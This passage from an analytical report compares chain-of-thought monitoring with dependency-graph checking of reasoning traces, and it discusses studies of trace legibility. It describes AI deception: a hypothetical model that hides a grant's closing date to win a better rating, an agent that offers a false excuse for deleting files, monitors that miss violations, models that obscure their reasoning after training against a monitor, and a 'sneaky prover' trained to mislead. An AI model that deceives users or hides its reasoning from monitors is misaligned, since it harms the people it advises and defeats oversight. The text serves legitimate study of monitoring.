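Part of the advantage probably comes from the questions, which concern why the agent acted. An approved expense claim looks the same whether the agent approved it because of the receipts or because of the manager's friend. A monitor that sees only the approval has almost no evidence of the reason. One that reads the trace might find it, though experiments with hints show that models often fail to mention what influenced them. If the question is whether the agent broke a rule, the log of its actions may be enough. The result therefore supports reading traces to find out why a model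 acted, but traces may not help with every kind of violation.

### Intent and validity

Suppose a charity asks a model whether a grant covers a trip to Lyon. The model replies with a small tree: the grant covers visits to partner organizations, and the trip is a visit to the charity's partner in Lyon, so the grant covers the trip. The premises are true and the step is reasonable. But the grant expires before the trip, and the trace contains the sentence "They'll rate me higher if I say yes, so I'll leave out the closing date." Anyone who reads the trace can see that the model left out the date on purpose, which the tree doesn't show.

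Now suppose the model is trying to help but reasons badly. It writes that the grant comes from a French foundation and that Lyon is in France, so the grant covers the trip. A monitor looking for bad intentions would find none, but the charity would still get bad advice. Step checking would catch this mistake, because the foundation's location has no bearing on what the grant covers.

Supporters of monitoring and supporters of proof structure often miss each other's point because they have different failures in mind. A monitor can still use a trace that is disorderly and full of bad arguments, since one revealing sentence may be enough. If a checker only wants to know whether the conclusion follows, a proof tree is still useful even when the model found its answer some other way. These limitations become serious when someone uses a clean trace as evidence that the answer is right, or a valid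 tree as evidence that the model is honest.

The two aims can lead to opposite judgments of a guess. Emmons and colleagues give full coverage to a model that openly guesses on a multiple-choice question, because the text accurately reports that the model had no reasons. PARC should reject the same answer because nothing supports it.

The two aims overlap. Coverage is close to the sufficiency test for an entailment step, since both measure whether a reader would have to supply something important. But coverage applies to the whole text, and it allows contradictions and abandoned attempts as long as the necessary reasoning appears somewhere. A trace can have perfect coverage and still leave the reader to work out which parts support the answer.

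For everyday questions outside mathematics, a checker will probably need to assess validity more often than intent. Entailer's mistake about desert plants, for example, gives no reason to suspect bad intent. Intent matters more when a model acts on its own, could gain from misleading people, or can do damage before anyone checks its argument.

### A trace that made monitoring worse

The strongest evidence against relying on the trace comes from one AISI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, for violations. The monitor missed 19% of violations when given only the log of actions and 51% when also given the full trace. *Exame* (2026), a Brazilian magazine, reported these figures, and the primary document is OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November. According to *Exame*, the card does not give the number of records compared or explain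 why the monitor did worse with the trace.

The monitor's sensitivity fell from 0.81 without the trace to 0.49 with it. It may also have raised fewer false alarms with the trace, but that could hardly make up for so many missed violations. For its g-mean to stay the same, it would have had to flag about 40% of harmless records without the trace and none with it.

AISI warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. Shared blind spots alone don't explain the change, since the same monitor also did the job without the trace, but they might if GPT-6.2 Astra is especially likely to accept reasoning that resembles its own. Using a monitor from another developer would be a good way to test this, but OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process full traces. AISI said this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

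The result comes from one simulation with one pair of models, and monitors that read both traces and actions catch some serious misbehavior. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a commentary on the same system card, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that they can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. But he expects OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring to soon have little value in the cases that matter most.

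Another possible explanation is that the traces contained plausible excuses and the monitor accepted them. If so, proof structure could help with monitoring after all. Suppose an agent deletes a colleague's files and writes in its trace that the colleague asked it to. The stated intention is harmless, so a monitor looking for bad intentions may not flag the deletion. A checker who treats the request as a premise would look for it in the log. An experiment could test this by giving the same monitor the log alone, the log with the full trace, and the log with the trace's factual claims listed for checking.

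## Do dependency graphs fit long reasoning traces?

Listing a trace's factual claims for a checker means separating them from the rest of the text, such as plans, doubts, repetitions and abandoned attempts. PARC's test solutions had about seven steps each and contained little of this other material. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, writes an average of 456 steps for one problem from the AIME mathematics competition.

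That figure comes from *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which describes a detailed scheme for turning long traces into dependency graphs. A different group wrote *The Format Tax*.

### Labels for steps and links

A step in ReasoningFlow is usually a sentence, but annotators split a sentence when its parts serve different purposes. For example, they split "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" into a calculation and a plan.

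Every step gets one of eight labels. Reasoning derives something new from earlier steps, and Fact states general knowledge that doesn't depend on them. Restatement repeats earlier text, Example illustrates it, and Assumption introduces a premise that may be false. Planning states what comes next, Reflection comments on an earlier step, and Conclusion gives a provisional or final answer.

The links have 14 labels in four groups:

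| Group | Links from an earlier step to a later one |
|---|---|
| Reason | *infer* (premise to result), *execute* (plan to the step that carries it out), *restate*, *elaborate-fact*, *exemplify* |
| Plan | *proceed* (whatever prompts a plan), *verify* (a step to the plan to check it), *decompose* (plan to a smaller plan), *backtrack* (plan to an alternative) |
| Reflect | *positive*, *negative*, *uncertain* (a step to a comment on it) |
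| Validate | *support* (a step to another that independently reaches the same claim), *attack* (a step to one that contradicts or corrects it) |

Only *infer* is clearly a premise link. To choose which steps to link, Lee and colleagues adopt PARC's rule that the linked steps should include everything needed to judge the new one and nothing more.

The ReasoningFlow graphs are far from being trees. Linguists often represent a text's structure as a tree whose links never cross, and fitting these graphs to that form would mean deleting about 43% of their links.

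### The refrigerator trace with its false start

Under this scheme, the refrigerator trace might look like this:

| Line | Text | Label | Incoming links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question is whether an open refrigerator cools a closed, insulated kitchen. | Restatement | *restate*: question |
| 2 | Cold air comes out of the open door, so the kitchen cools. | Conclusion | *infer*: question |
| 3 | Wait, the heat has to go somewhere. | Planning | *verify*: 2 |
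| 4 | A refrigerator takes heat from the air inside it and releases it into the room. | Fact | *execute*: 3 |
| 5 | With the door open, the air inside is the room's air. | Reasoning | *infer*: question |
| 6 | So the heat taken from the room returns to it. | Reasoning | *infer*: 4, 5 |
| 7 | The motor adds heat made from electricity. | Fact | None |
| 8 | So the room warms. | Conclusion | *infer*: question, 6, 7; *attack*: 2 |

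The *attack* link records that line 8 replaces the answer in line 2, a relation not stated in the trace itself. The *infer* link from the question to line 8 supplies the premise that the kitchen is closed and insulated.

The labels on the links help a checker trace which later steps an error affected. Someone who followed every link forward from line 2 would pass through lines 3, 4 and 6 to the final answer, and would wrongly attribute that answer to a mistake the model had already caught. Following only the *infer* links correctly shows that the answer doesn't depend on the mistake, because none of them leaves line 2.

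Line 3 is hard to label because it states a general fact but also starts a check of line 2. An annotator who labels it a Fact will have no plan to attach the *verify* link to, so the label given to a step changes the links around it. Lee and colleagues found that disagreements about links commonly arose this way.

### How well people and models agree

Four of the researchers labelled 31 traces by hand, with two working separately on each trace. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.89 for the steps and 0.92 for the links, which matched only if they had the same label and joined the same pair of steps. Weir and colleagues' annotators reached only 0.53 when scoring whether a step's premises entail its conclusion. The tasks are very different, but the contrast suggests that people can agree on which statements an argument uses even when they disagree about whether it succeeds.

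One researcher had already divided the traces into steps, so the annotators' agreement doesn't show whether people would divide them the same way. The questions were all in mathematics, physics and chemistry, so we don't know how well people would agree on a legal or political argument.

Lee and colleagues then used Gemini models to label 1,260 traces containing about 248,000 steps. The traces came from three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B) and two ordinary language models. The models answered 30 AIME problems, 198 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA-Diamond, and 24 debating topics, such as whether to prohibit flag burning.

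The best model's links had an F1 score of 0.65 against labels that people had produced independently. The score was higher, at 0.87, when a person instead edited the machine's output for 30 traces and the original was compared with the edited version.

The editor started with a finished graph and probably kept any link that seemed acceptable, even where someone labelling from scratch would have chosen a different one. Missing links are also easy to overlook among hundreds of steps. Lee and colleagues expect that labelling from scratch would give lower agreement. The tests also used different traces, and only one person did the editing.

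So 0.87 shows roughly how much of the output a reviewer will accept, and 0.65 shows how closely it matches what people produce unaided. The fairest comparison with human agreement uses alpha for both, which is 0.68 between the machine and people and 0.92 between people. Some machine errors are wrong labels on real links, which do less harm than missing links. But the large dataset is somewhat worse than these scores imply, because the best model repeatedly failed on 289 of the traces and a weaker one replaced it for those.

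### Most faulty steps never reach the answer

To find errors, Lee and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge each Reasoning step in the AIME and GPQA traces. It saw the question and the steps up to two links back. They then used the graph to see whether each faulty step had contributed to an answer. These are the results for the reasoning models:

| Model and test | Faulty steps | Never reach an answer | Feed a correct answer | Lead to a wrong answer |
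|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, AIME | 123 | 79.7% | 9.8% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME | 215 | 89.3% | 3.7% | 7.0% |
| GPT-oss-120B, AIME | 61 | 63.9% | 3.3% | 32.8% |
| QwQ-32B, GPQA | 3,398 | 82.8% | 6.0% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 2,928 | 86.4% | 5.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-oss-120B, GPQA | 1,409 | 75.2% | 7.7% | 17.1% |

On average, 79.6% of the faulty steps never reach the final answer, 6.0% reach a correct answer and 14.4% lead to a wrong one. Lee and colleagues also report that 32.8% of the faulty steps that reach an answer reach a correct one. This seems inconsistent with the averages, which give about 29% (6.0 out of 20.4).

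The discrepancy comes from how the rows are combined. Averaging the six rows' shares gives 32.8%, while pooling all the errors gives 489 out of 1,403, or 34.9%. The shares in individual rows range from 9% to 48%, so the data don't support a more precise figure than "about a third".

Averaging the rows also gives the 399 AIME errors as much weight as the 7,735 from GPQA. Of all the errors pooled together, 82.8% never reach an answer and 11.2% lead to a wrong one. About 95% of the pooled errors come from multiple-choice questions, where a model can make a mistake and still pick the right option.

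The main finding seems sound. The researchers read 30 of the unused errors and found that only three had a missing link to the answer. In 12 cases the model had switched to another approach, and in 10 it had noticed and corrected the mistake. When GPT-5.1 relabelled DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces, the share of unused errors barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.7%.

The split among the remaining errors is much less certain. With GPT-5.1's labels, the share leading to a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%, and the share contributing to a correct one rose from 3.7% to 9.2%. When the researchers checked 153 steps that the judge had flagged, 94 were clearly wrong, 29 were partly wrong and 30 were not wrong. The check doesn't measure how many errors the judge missed.

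### Step checking in a trace full of errors

A checker for short solutions can reasonably reject any solution with a faulty step. The same rule would discard a lot of good reasoning in long traces. On GPQA, the judge flagged an average of 17 steps per QwQ-32B trace.

A checker with a dependency graph can start at the final answer, follow the premise links backwards, and check only the steps they lead to. In the traces Lee and colleagues studied, this would skip about four fifths of the flagged errors.

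This makes the checker depend heavily on the links, since a missed link hides every step that leads to the answer only through it. If a false premise leads to the answer through a single chain of five links, and the extractor finds each link independently with probability 0.9, it finds all five with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The premise would therefore be hidden from the checker in about four cases out of ten.

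An argument can also reach a correct answer despite an error. Someone who only wants to predict whether the answer is right might ignore the error, but someone who wants a sound argument should still reject the argument.

The labels on the steps help even without the links. Plans and reflections contain no claims that could be invalid, but 24% to 51% of the errors flagged by models trained to score individual steps were in such text. Assumptions also need special handling, because a proof by contradiction deliberately starts from a false one, which a checker should not mark as an error. Lee and colleagues found 161 proof-by-contradiction patterns and 2,514 in which a model worked through alternative assumptions one after another.

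Errors in ordinary language models affect the final answer more often than errors in reasoning models do. On GPQA, 39% of Qwen2.5-32B's errors and 29% of DeepSeek-V3's had no effect on the answer, compared with 75% to 86% for the reasoning models. The AIME results are inconsistent, at 34% and 90%, but the GPQA figures help explain why step checking looked easier when researchers tested it on short chains of thought.

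### Local corrections and expressed doubt

Reasoning models often check a solution after finishing it, and earlier research concentrated on these checks. Lee and colleagues found that models check themselves more often along the way, about 19 times per trace compared with six checks of a complete answer. In one chemistry trace, the model gives the weight of a group of atoms as 31 and soon corrects it to 45.

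When a model explicitly corrected a step, the judge rated 64% of the original steps and 84% of the replacements as correct. Of the replacements, 20% supported a correct final answer, compared with 5% of the original steps. Since most of the original steps had already passed the judge, either the judge missed problems that the model caught, or models often replace steps that were fine.

A model's comments on its own steps also give some indication of whether those steps are correct. On AIME and GPQA, 78.1% of steps with a positive comment were correct, compared with 66.2% of those with an uncertain comment and 45.6% of those with a negative one. A checker with limited time could therefore start with the steps that received negative or uncertain comments.

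Doubt alone is a weak signal, though. More than a fifth of the approved steps were faulty, and almost half of the rejected ones were correct. The signal's strength also depends on which model labels the graph. For DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces, the gap between positive and negative comments was 29 points with Gemini's labels but 15 with GPT-5.1's.

In the debating topics, approving comments were similarly attached to stronger arguments. A model scored each step by finding similar arguments that crowdworkers had already rated and averaging their ratings, which does not measure whether the step follows. Such ratings also vary a lot. Two nearly identical arguments against capital punishment, both resting on the will of God, had scores of 0.42 and 1.0. Lee and colleagues did not follow errors through the debating traces, so their most useful result for step checking comes only from mathematics and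 science.

### Trees that record a search

Several simpler schemes also describe traces as trees, but the root is the unsolved problem and the branches are the model's attempts to solve it, so these are not entailment trees.

*ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trace in two layers. The first is a tree of partial solutions, each building on its parent. The second records the order in which the model visits these solutions and labels each move as a calculation, a verification or a return to an earlier point to try something else.

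One of their puzzles is to make 24 from the numbers 3, 11, 11 and 12. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 Mini and DeepSeek-R1 all found (3 − 11/11) × 12. Claude went straight to the answer, Grok checked it first, and DeepSeek-R1 tried other combinations before finding it. All three would score the same on final-answer accuracy, but their differences are immediately visible in the second layer.

Zeng and colleagues also calculate measures such as the share of solutions that a model derives after it already has a correct one. These measures describe how a model searches, but they don't show which premises a checker should read together, because a partial solution has only one parent. Line 6 of the refrigerator trace depends on both line 4 and line 5, so the tree would have to place one of them under the other.

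Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the structure. On puzzles like the one above, its trees and moves scored 0.94 for similarity to human annotations, but the tree score compares only shape, and the move score compares only how often one kind of move follows another. On competition mathematics, people judged about 80% of its first attempts at extraction correct. That is encouraging for a scheme with so few labels, though partial solutions might be harder for a model to recognize in an argument about policy.

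LCoT2Tree, which Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, builds its tree in five stages:

1. A language model summarizes the trace as a numbered sketch of its main steps.
2. A program splits the full text at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively".
3. The language model matches each piece of text to one or more steps in the sketch.
4. It labels each piece's role relative to the one before: continuing, exploring, backtracking or verifying.
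5. A program adds the pieces to the tree in order. A piece that moves on to a later step of the sketch goes below the previous one. A piece that doesn't starts a new branch from an earlier point.

The links therefore show progress through the sketch, not which pieces serve as premises for others. Splitting the refrigerator trace at "Wait" would separate the false start from the rest, but lines 3 to 8 would still form a single piece at that stage. A checker could see that the model changed direction but would still have to find the premises of each conclusion.

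Jiang and colleagues built the trees to study what distinguishes successful traces. They trained a neural network to predict from a tree's structure alone whether the answer was correct, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Averaged over five reasoning models, the network was 5.6 points more accurate than a prediction based on the trace's length. The gain was largest on MMLU-Pro, a set of questions from many academic subjects, where it ranged from 7 to 15 points. On programming problems, it was less than two points.

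### Error patterns in the shape of a graph

*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) replaced the tree with a graph in which a step can have several premises. Its system, CoT2Graph, uses a small language model to classify the relation between every pair of steps and rate its strength. CoT2Graph then merges steps that repeat each other. As in LCoT2Tree, a neural network predicts from the structure whether the answer is correct.

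CoT2Graph's richer graph improved predictions only slightly. On GPQA traces from three small reasoning models, its accuracy was 64.8% to 70.5%, between 1.8 and 2.5 points higher than LCoT2Tree's. On one model's traces, a network given the same step and link features, but not how the steps were connected, scored 68.4%, 2.1 points below the full system. Accuracy varied by about that much across train-test splits.

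Banfi and colleagues used the network to develop a classification of structural errors, including two patterns in the graph's shape. Correct traces tend to have early planning steps that lead to several lines of work. Incorrect traces more often lack these steps, and they tend to contain overloaded steps that combine many earlier results.

Of the other two patterns, one is stating a conclusion before the steps it depends on, and the other is branching and repeating more than the problem requires. The classification describes associations, and Banfi and colleagues make clear that an overloaded step may not have caused the wrong answer. A difficult question could produce both the overloaded step and the wrong answer.

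The pattern of stating conclusions too early needs careful interpretation, because many good solutions start with a guess. All the links originally run forward, so a step can appear to come before its premises only after the system merges repeated steps. If a trace starts with a guess that the room warms, works through the heat flows and then repeats the conclusion, the merged step will depend on reasoning that came after the guess. False steps showed this pattern more often than correct ones, but only by about seven percentage points.

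Banfi and colleagues also trained a network to classify individual steps as correct, partly false or false. The most important result for oversight is that it recognized only 7.0% of the partly false steps and 7.9% of the false ones, although a similar network recognized about two thirds of the redundant steps.

In the faulty version of the PARC refrigerator example, the refrigerator destroys heat instead of releasing it into the room, but lines 4 to 8 have the same premise links as in the sound version. A checker can use the graph to find which sentences to read together, but can't tell a false premise from a true one without reading them.

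### What a graph costs

The choice between one query per step and one per pair of steps, which also arose in PARC, matters much more for long traces. A trace of n steps has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so querying every pair in the average QwQ-32B trace on AIME, which has 456 steps, would take 103,740 queries. Lee and colleagues query once per step, which takes 456.

The saving in text is smaller than the saving in queries. Each of the 456 queries includes the earlier steps, so together they contain about 104,000 copies of them. The pairwise method sends two steps per query, or about 207,000 copies in total, and repeats the instructions and the question every time. Both totals grow with the square of the trace's length, so annotating a trace twice as long takes about four times as much text.

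Banfi and colleagues reduce the computation needed for pairwise queries by using a model with 8 billion parameters. Their traces average 62 steps, and processing one takes 2.28 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. If time grows in proportion to the number of pairs, a trace of 456 steps would take about two hours. Time grew more slowly in their tests, and extending that trend gives about half an hour. Either would be acceptable for research but too slow for monitoring an agent as it works.

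Lee and colleagues report spending about $2,600 on their 1,260 graphs, or $2 per trace. This may be an overestimate, because the totals match the more expensive model's price for every token, and a cheaper model did part of the work. Most uses would need only some of the labels. For example, tracing premises back from the answer doesn't require knowing which step is an example of which. A checker might also query only the steps it reaches, which would save the most on traces with many abandoned attempts.

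### Graphs that make traces shorter

Coarse graphs can be very cheap to build. Yuan, He and colleagues (2026) spent $20 on graphs for 3,335 traces, about 0.6 cents each, in *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs*. They used an inexpensive model and only two labels, "progress" for steps that advance the solution and "review" for steps that check or repeat it. The graphs averaged 28 steps.

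Yuan and colleagues wanted to reduce the cost of running reasoning models. A program deletes a review step if fewer than two later steps depend on it, directly or indirectly, or if it comes in the last tenth of the graph's depth. This cut the average number of review steps from 16.8 to 4.5. They trained models on the shortened traces and then used reinforcement learning that also rewarded brevity. On five sets of mathematics problems, the larger model's traces became 43% shorter, and its average accuracy rose from 59.7% to 61.0%.

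The deletions removed some useful reasoning. A model answered correctly 99.0% of the time from the original traces and 93.7% of the time from the shortened ones. Cutting the traces to the same length without using the graph gave 73.6%, so using the graph preserved much more of the reasoning needed to answer correctly.

This use of graphs has a serious disadvantage for someone overseeing the model. Words such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe" became rarer after training, and Lee and colleagues found that comments of this kind are a sign of error. Korbak and colleagues also warn that pressures such as rewarding short traces could make the text less informative.

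The rule about later steps is especially likely to delete a doubt that the model raised and then ignored. Suppose the refrigerator trace included the line "If it's full of frozen food, the room might cool at first", and no later line built on it. The program would treat the line as a review step with no descendants and remove it, although only that line would show a checker when the answer fails.

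## Can traces trained by reinforcement learning be read step by step?

Yuan and colleagues deliberately rewarded shorter traces, but developers usually reward only the final answer. The model then gets the same reward whether its trace is in clear English, a mixture of languages or a private shorthand. This training doesn't necessarily make traces unreadable, but nothing in the reward prevents it.

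DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the best-known early case, often mixed languages within one solution. Training reinforced the whole text of a correct attempt, so a Chinese step in a correct English solution became more likely too. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a small reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek found that this reward slightly lowered accuracy but kept it because it made the solutions easier for people to read.

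Mixed languages are a minor obstacle to step checking. If line 6 of the refrigerator trace were in Chinese, a checker could translate it and still compare it with lines 4 and 5. Other obstacles are more serious. The words may make no sense, or the trace may be too long to read. The model may do the important reasoning without writing it down, or the developer may keep the trace private. Proof structure can help with only some of these problems.

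### The dispute over illegible traces

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) tested 14 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Ten were reasoning models: R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3 235B and six Claude models. GPT-4o scored how illegible the text was. Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote passages that made little sense, then returned to ordinary prose for its answer.

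In one example, R1 began working out how many products a chemical reaction could yield in plain English, but later wrote that "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2". A chemist can guess that "benz Sibelius" means benzyne, a molecule mentioned earlier in the trace, and can still check the claim. Further on, the trace contains "SO sulfuric Isaac get earlierDeut", which is not a recognizable claim, so a program that extracts premise links would have nothing to link there.

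R1 received an average score of 4.3 on 100 questions, with three attempts at each. But R1's parameters are public, so many companies host copies of it, and a badly configured copy can produce nonsense that has nothing to do with how DeepSeek trained the model. Another researcher reran Jose's code through a different hosting provider, with the same grader:

| R1 on 100 GPQA questions | Original host | Second host |
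|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partly correct. These figures come from the original data and differ slightly from those in the published paper, where, for example, 29.4% of traces score 7 or more.

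The difference in accuracy suggests that the first copy was damaged. If the strange text had been a better way of reasoning, the copy that produced it should have been more accurate. On the questions where the original traces averaged 7 or more, the first host's answers were wrong 78% of the time and the second's 48%. This probably exaggerates the gap, because those questions were selected for the first host's worst text, but the second host also did better overall. Nobody can now check either copy against DeepSeek's own service, which no longer offers R1.

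Jose found the objection convincing and conceded that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He said he should have tested whether each host was running the models properly. He also acknowledged that the grader had rated some passages highly illegible when they were readable but hard to follow.

Some of the other results may still hold. Jose cut off QwQ's traces where they first became illegible and made the model answer from what remained. Wrong answers rose by 36%, which he took as evidence that the model used the illegible text. But the cut also removed any readable reasoning that came later. Cutting readable traces at similar points would show how much of the increase came from losing the illegible passages.

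Jose also had QwQ answer each question 100 times and compared the legibility of its traces with their accuracy. The average correlation was only 0.06, so illegible reasoning gave the model no general advantage. He thinks the Qwen results depend less on the host, but he isn't confident.

The best remaining example of strange text is a trace from OpenAI's o3 that contained phrases such as "disclaim disclaim vantage". It comes from research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, so a faulty third-party copy is an unlikely cause. Reinforcement learning may well produce strange text in some models, but the evidence that it commonly does so in open models is now weak. The rerun also fits better with the very high legibility grade that Emmons and colleagues found for R1, although they graded only traces with correct answers.

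Proof structure is little help when a line of the trace makes no sense. A language model could rewrite the line in plain English and link it to other steps, but the checker would be judging the rewrite instead of the original. The rewrite might replace a passage that had no clear meaning with a clear, plausible sentence, making the argument look better than it was.

### How much a weaker model can use

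A trace that a capable grader finds easy to read may still confuse a weaker checker. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tests whether small models can use the reasoning of larger ones. Twelve open models each wrote one trace for each of 7,033 problems, producing 84,396 traces. The problems included 5,000 from competition mathematics, 448 science questions from GPQA and 1,585 logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test.

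The researchers gave the beginning of a trace to a small model, which had to continue it briefly and answer the question. They repeated this with more and more of the trace, using Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B. Only correct traces counted. If μ(x) is the small models' accuracy after the first x% of the steps, and X is the set of percentages tested, then the main measure, first-order transfer utility, is the average

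FOTU = (1 / |X|) × Σ μ(x)

Suppose a small model reads the refrigerator trace two lines at a time. It answers "cools" after two lines and after four, then "warms", the correct answer, after six and eight. Its score is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. A trace that jumped from the question to the conclusion would give the small model no help until the last line.

A trace could get a high score simply by stating the answer at the start. A second measure therefore looks at where small models first answer correctly. If h(x) is the share of traces for which this happens at x%, then second-order transfer utility is

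SOTU = −Σ h(x) log h(x) / log |X|

This measure is 0 if small models always start getting the answer right at the same point in the traces, and 1 if those points are spread evenly through them. It is meant to favor reasoning that becomes useful gradually. The two measures are negatively correlated (−0.51).

In the abstract, Roytburg and colleagues state that the most accurate models and the most efficient ones rank lowest for transfer utility. Their detailed results support only part of this. In the table below, the models are in order of accuracy, with 1 marking the shortest traces and the highest first-order transfer utility:

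| Model | Accuracy | Length rank | Transfer rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 5 | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 7 | 6 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 7 | 5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 2 | 8 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 9 | 4 |
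| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 7 |

The most accurate model ranks second to last in transfer utility, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, the next most accurate after the GPT-OSS models, rank first and third. The paper reports a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, while the ranks in this table give only about −0.17. Without the two GPT-OSS models, the correlation is about +0.27. With only 12 models, none of these figures is enough to show that better models generally write traces that are less useful to weaker ones.

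The paper's 95% confidence interval, from −0.42 to −0.36, is misleadingly narrow. Data from 12 independent models would give a far wider interval, so the calculation presumably counts many traces or problems as separate observations. The resulting estimate may be precise for these models, but it is weak evidence about whether the pattern would hold for others.

The claim about efficiency is much better supported. The six models with the shortest traces have the six lowest ranks for transfer utility. Traces averaged 686 tokens (short pieces of text) for Gemma-3-12B and 5,716 for OpenReasoning-32B. The ranking stayed fairly similar after a statistical adjustment for length, with a correlation of 0.73 with the original, so length isn't the whole explanation. Removing the parts of traces that already contained the answer also changed the ranking little.

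This is a reason to be careful about shortening traces to make them easier to check. Steps that are redundant for a strong model may be necessary for a weak one. A dependency graph makes long traces easier to check without deleting any steps, and excessive length is the problem that recovered premise links are best suited to solve.

### Whether usable traces are easier to check

Roytburg and colleagues also asked small models to judge whether complete traces were correct. Some of the wrong traces contained errors that a larger model had planted, and others came from problems that most of the 12 models had failed to solve. The researchers compared the judges' performance with the transfer utility of each model's correct traces.

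In mathematics, Phi-3-Mini's precision (the share of the traces it flagged that were wrong) correlated strongly with transfer utility, at 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for natural ones. Adjusting for length reduced these correlations to 0.84 and 0.48. Recall (the share of wrong traces that it flagged) also tended to rise with transfer utility.

Planted errors again made checking look easier. With GPT-OSS-120B's traces, the judges' F1 score was 0.83 for planted errors but 0.47 for natural ones. With DeepSeek-R1's, it fell only from 0.90 to 0.85. The natural errors came from problems whose difficulty varied from model to model, so differences in the traces may not fully explain why the drop was larger for GPT-OSS-120B.

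The benefit was smaller outside mathematics. On the LSAT puzzles with planted errors, traces with higher transfer utility had fewer false alarms, but their errors were not caught more often. On the GPQA science questions, no positive relationship remained after the adjustment for length. Without that adjustment, Phi-3-Mini's precision on natural errors was lower for traces with higher transfer utility.

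Roytburg and colleagues suggest that the small models lacked the necessary scientific knowledge. A puzzle supplies most of the facts needed to check an inference, but a chemistry question often doesn't. Premise links don't supply that knowledge either, as the example of the refrigerator that destroys heat showed.

The results are correlations, so they don't show that raising a model's transfer utility would make it easier to check. The study also included no human readers, and a person might find a 5,000-token trace exhausting even if its repetitions help a small language model. The judges were much weaker than the systems developers normally use for monitoring.

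### Training models to be checked

Transfer utility measures a by-product of training. Developers could instead reward a model for reasoning that a weaker checker can verify. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*.

The researchers trained a small verifier to recognize correct solutions and a larger model, the prover, to write solutions in two roles. The helpful prover was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier rated as convincing, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that it rated as convincing. The researchers then trained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process. A model rewarded only for convincing the verifier could learn to exploit the verifier's weaknesses, so training on the sneaky prover's solutions helps the verifier resist deception.

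As training continued, the verifier became harder to fool, and people with limited time judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately but the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately. The training meant to make solutions easier to check therefore also produced a model that was better at misleading people.

Kirchner and colleagues trained the solutions a model writes for a reader, not its private reasoning trace. The same method could improve a separate entailment tree. The verifier could judge each step, and the sneaky prover could learn to write trees with false premises or gaps. Outside mathematics, though, someone would first have to decide which conclusions and steps were correct.

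Ordinary reward models, which developers use to score outputs during training, don't seem to encourage usable reasoning on their own. On 1,761 problems that all 12 models solved, Roytburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between transfer utility and the scores of three reward models, including one trained specifically to judge individual steps in mathematics.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a different reward that needs neither a verifier nor labels. It favors traces that are informative about the model's own output. The relevant quantity is mutual information, the amount by which reading one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a question Q, a trace C and an output Y, it can be written as

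I(C; Y | Q) = H(Y | Q) − H(Y | Q, C)

H measures uncertainty. If a reader of the refrigerator question considers "warms" and "cools" equally likely, and the trace makes it certain that the model will answer "warms", the trace provides one bit of information. If the trace leaves both answers equally likely, it provides none.

The group tested this on three models whose traces had become harder to monitor. One had been trained to compress its reasoning, another had learned to obscure what it was doing after being trained against a monitor, and the third had received extra training on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose traces nobody had deliberately made worse.

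A trace can be informative about the answer without being a sound argument for it. For example, "Refrigerators are cold, but I'll say it warms" predicts the answer perfectly but gives no good reason for it. In principle, a trace written in a private code could also carry a lot of information about the output and still be unreadable. This reward therefore helps more directly with monitoring than with checking validity, whereas the verifier in a prover-verifier game judges whether a solution is correct.

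Both methods apply pressure to the text. Korbak and colleagues warn that such pressure can make a trace less revealing if developers apply it to the reasoning itself. OpenAI generally tries not to grade traces during reinforcement learning. It discovered that it had accidentally graded them for several models, but it found no clear loss of monitorability in its analyses. This suggests that limited pressure doesn't always do obvious damage, though OpenAI still expects that enough pressure would.

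### Missing reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

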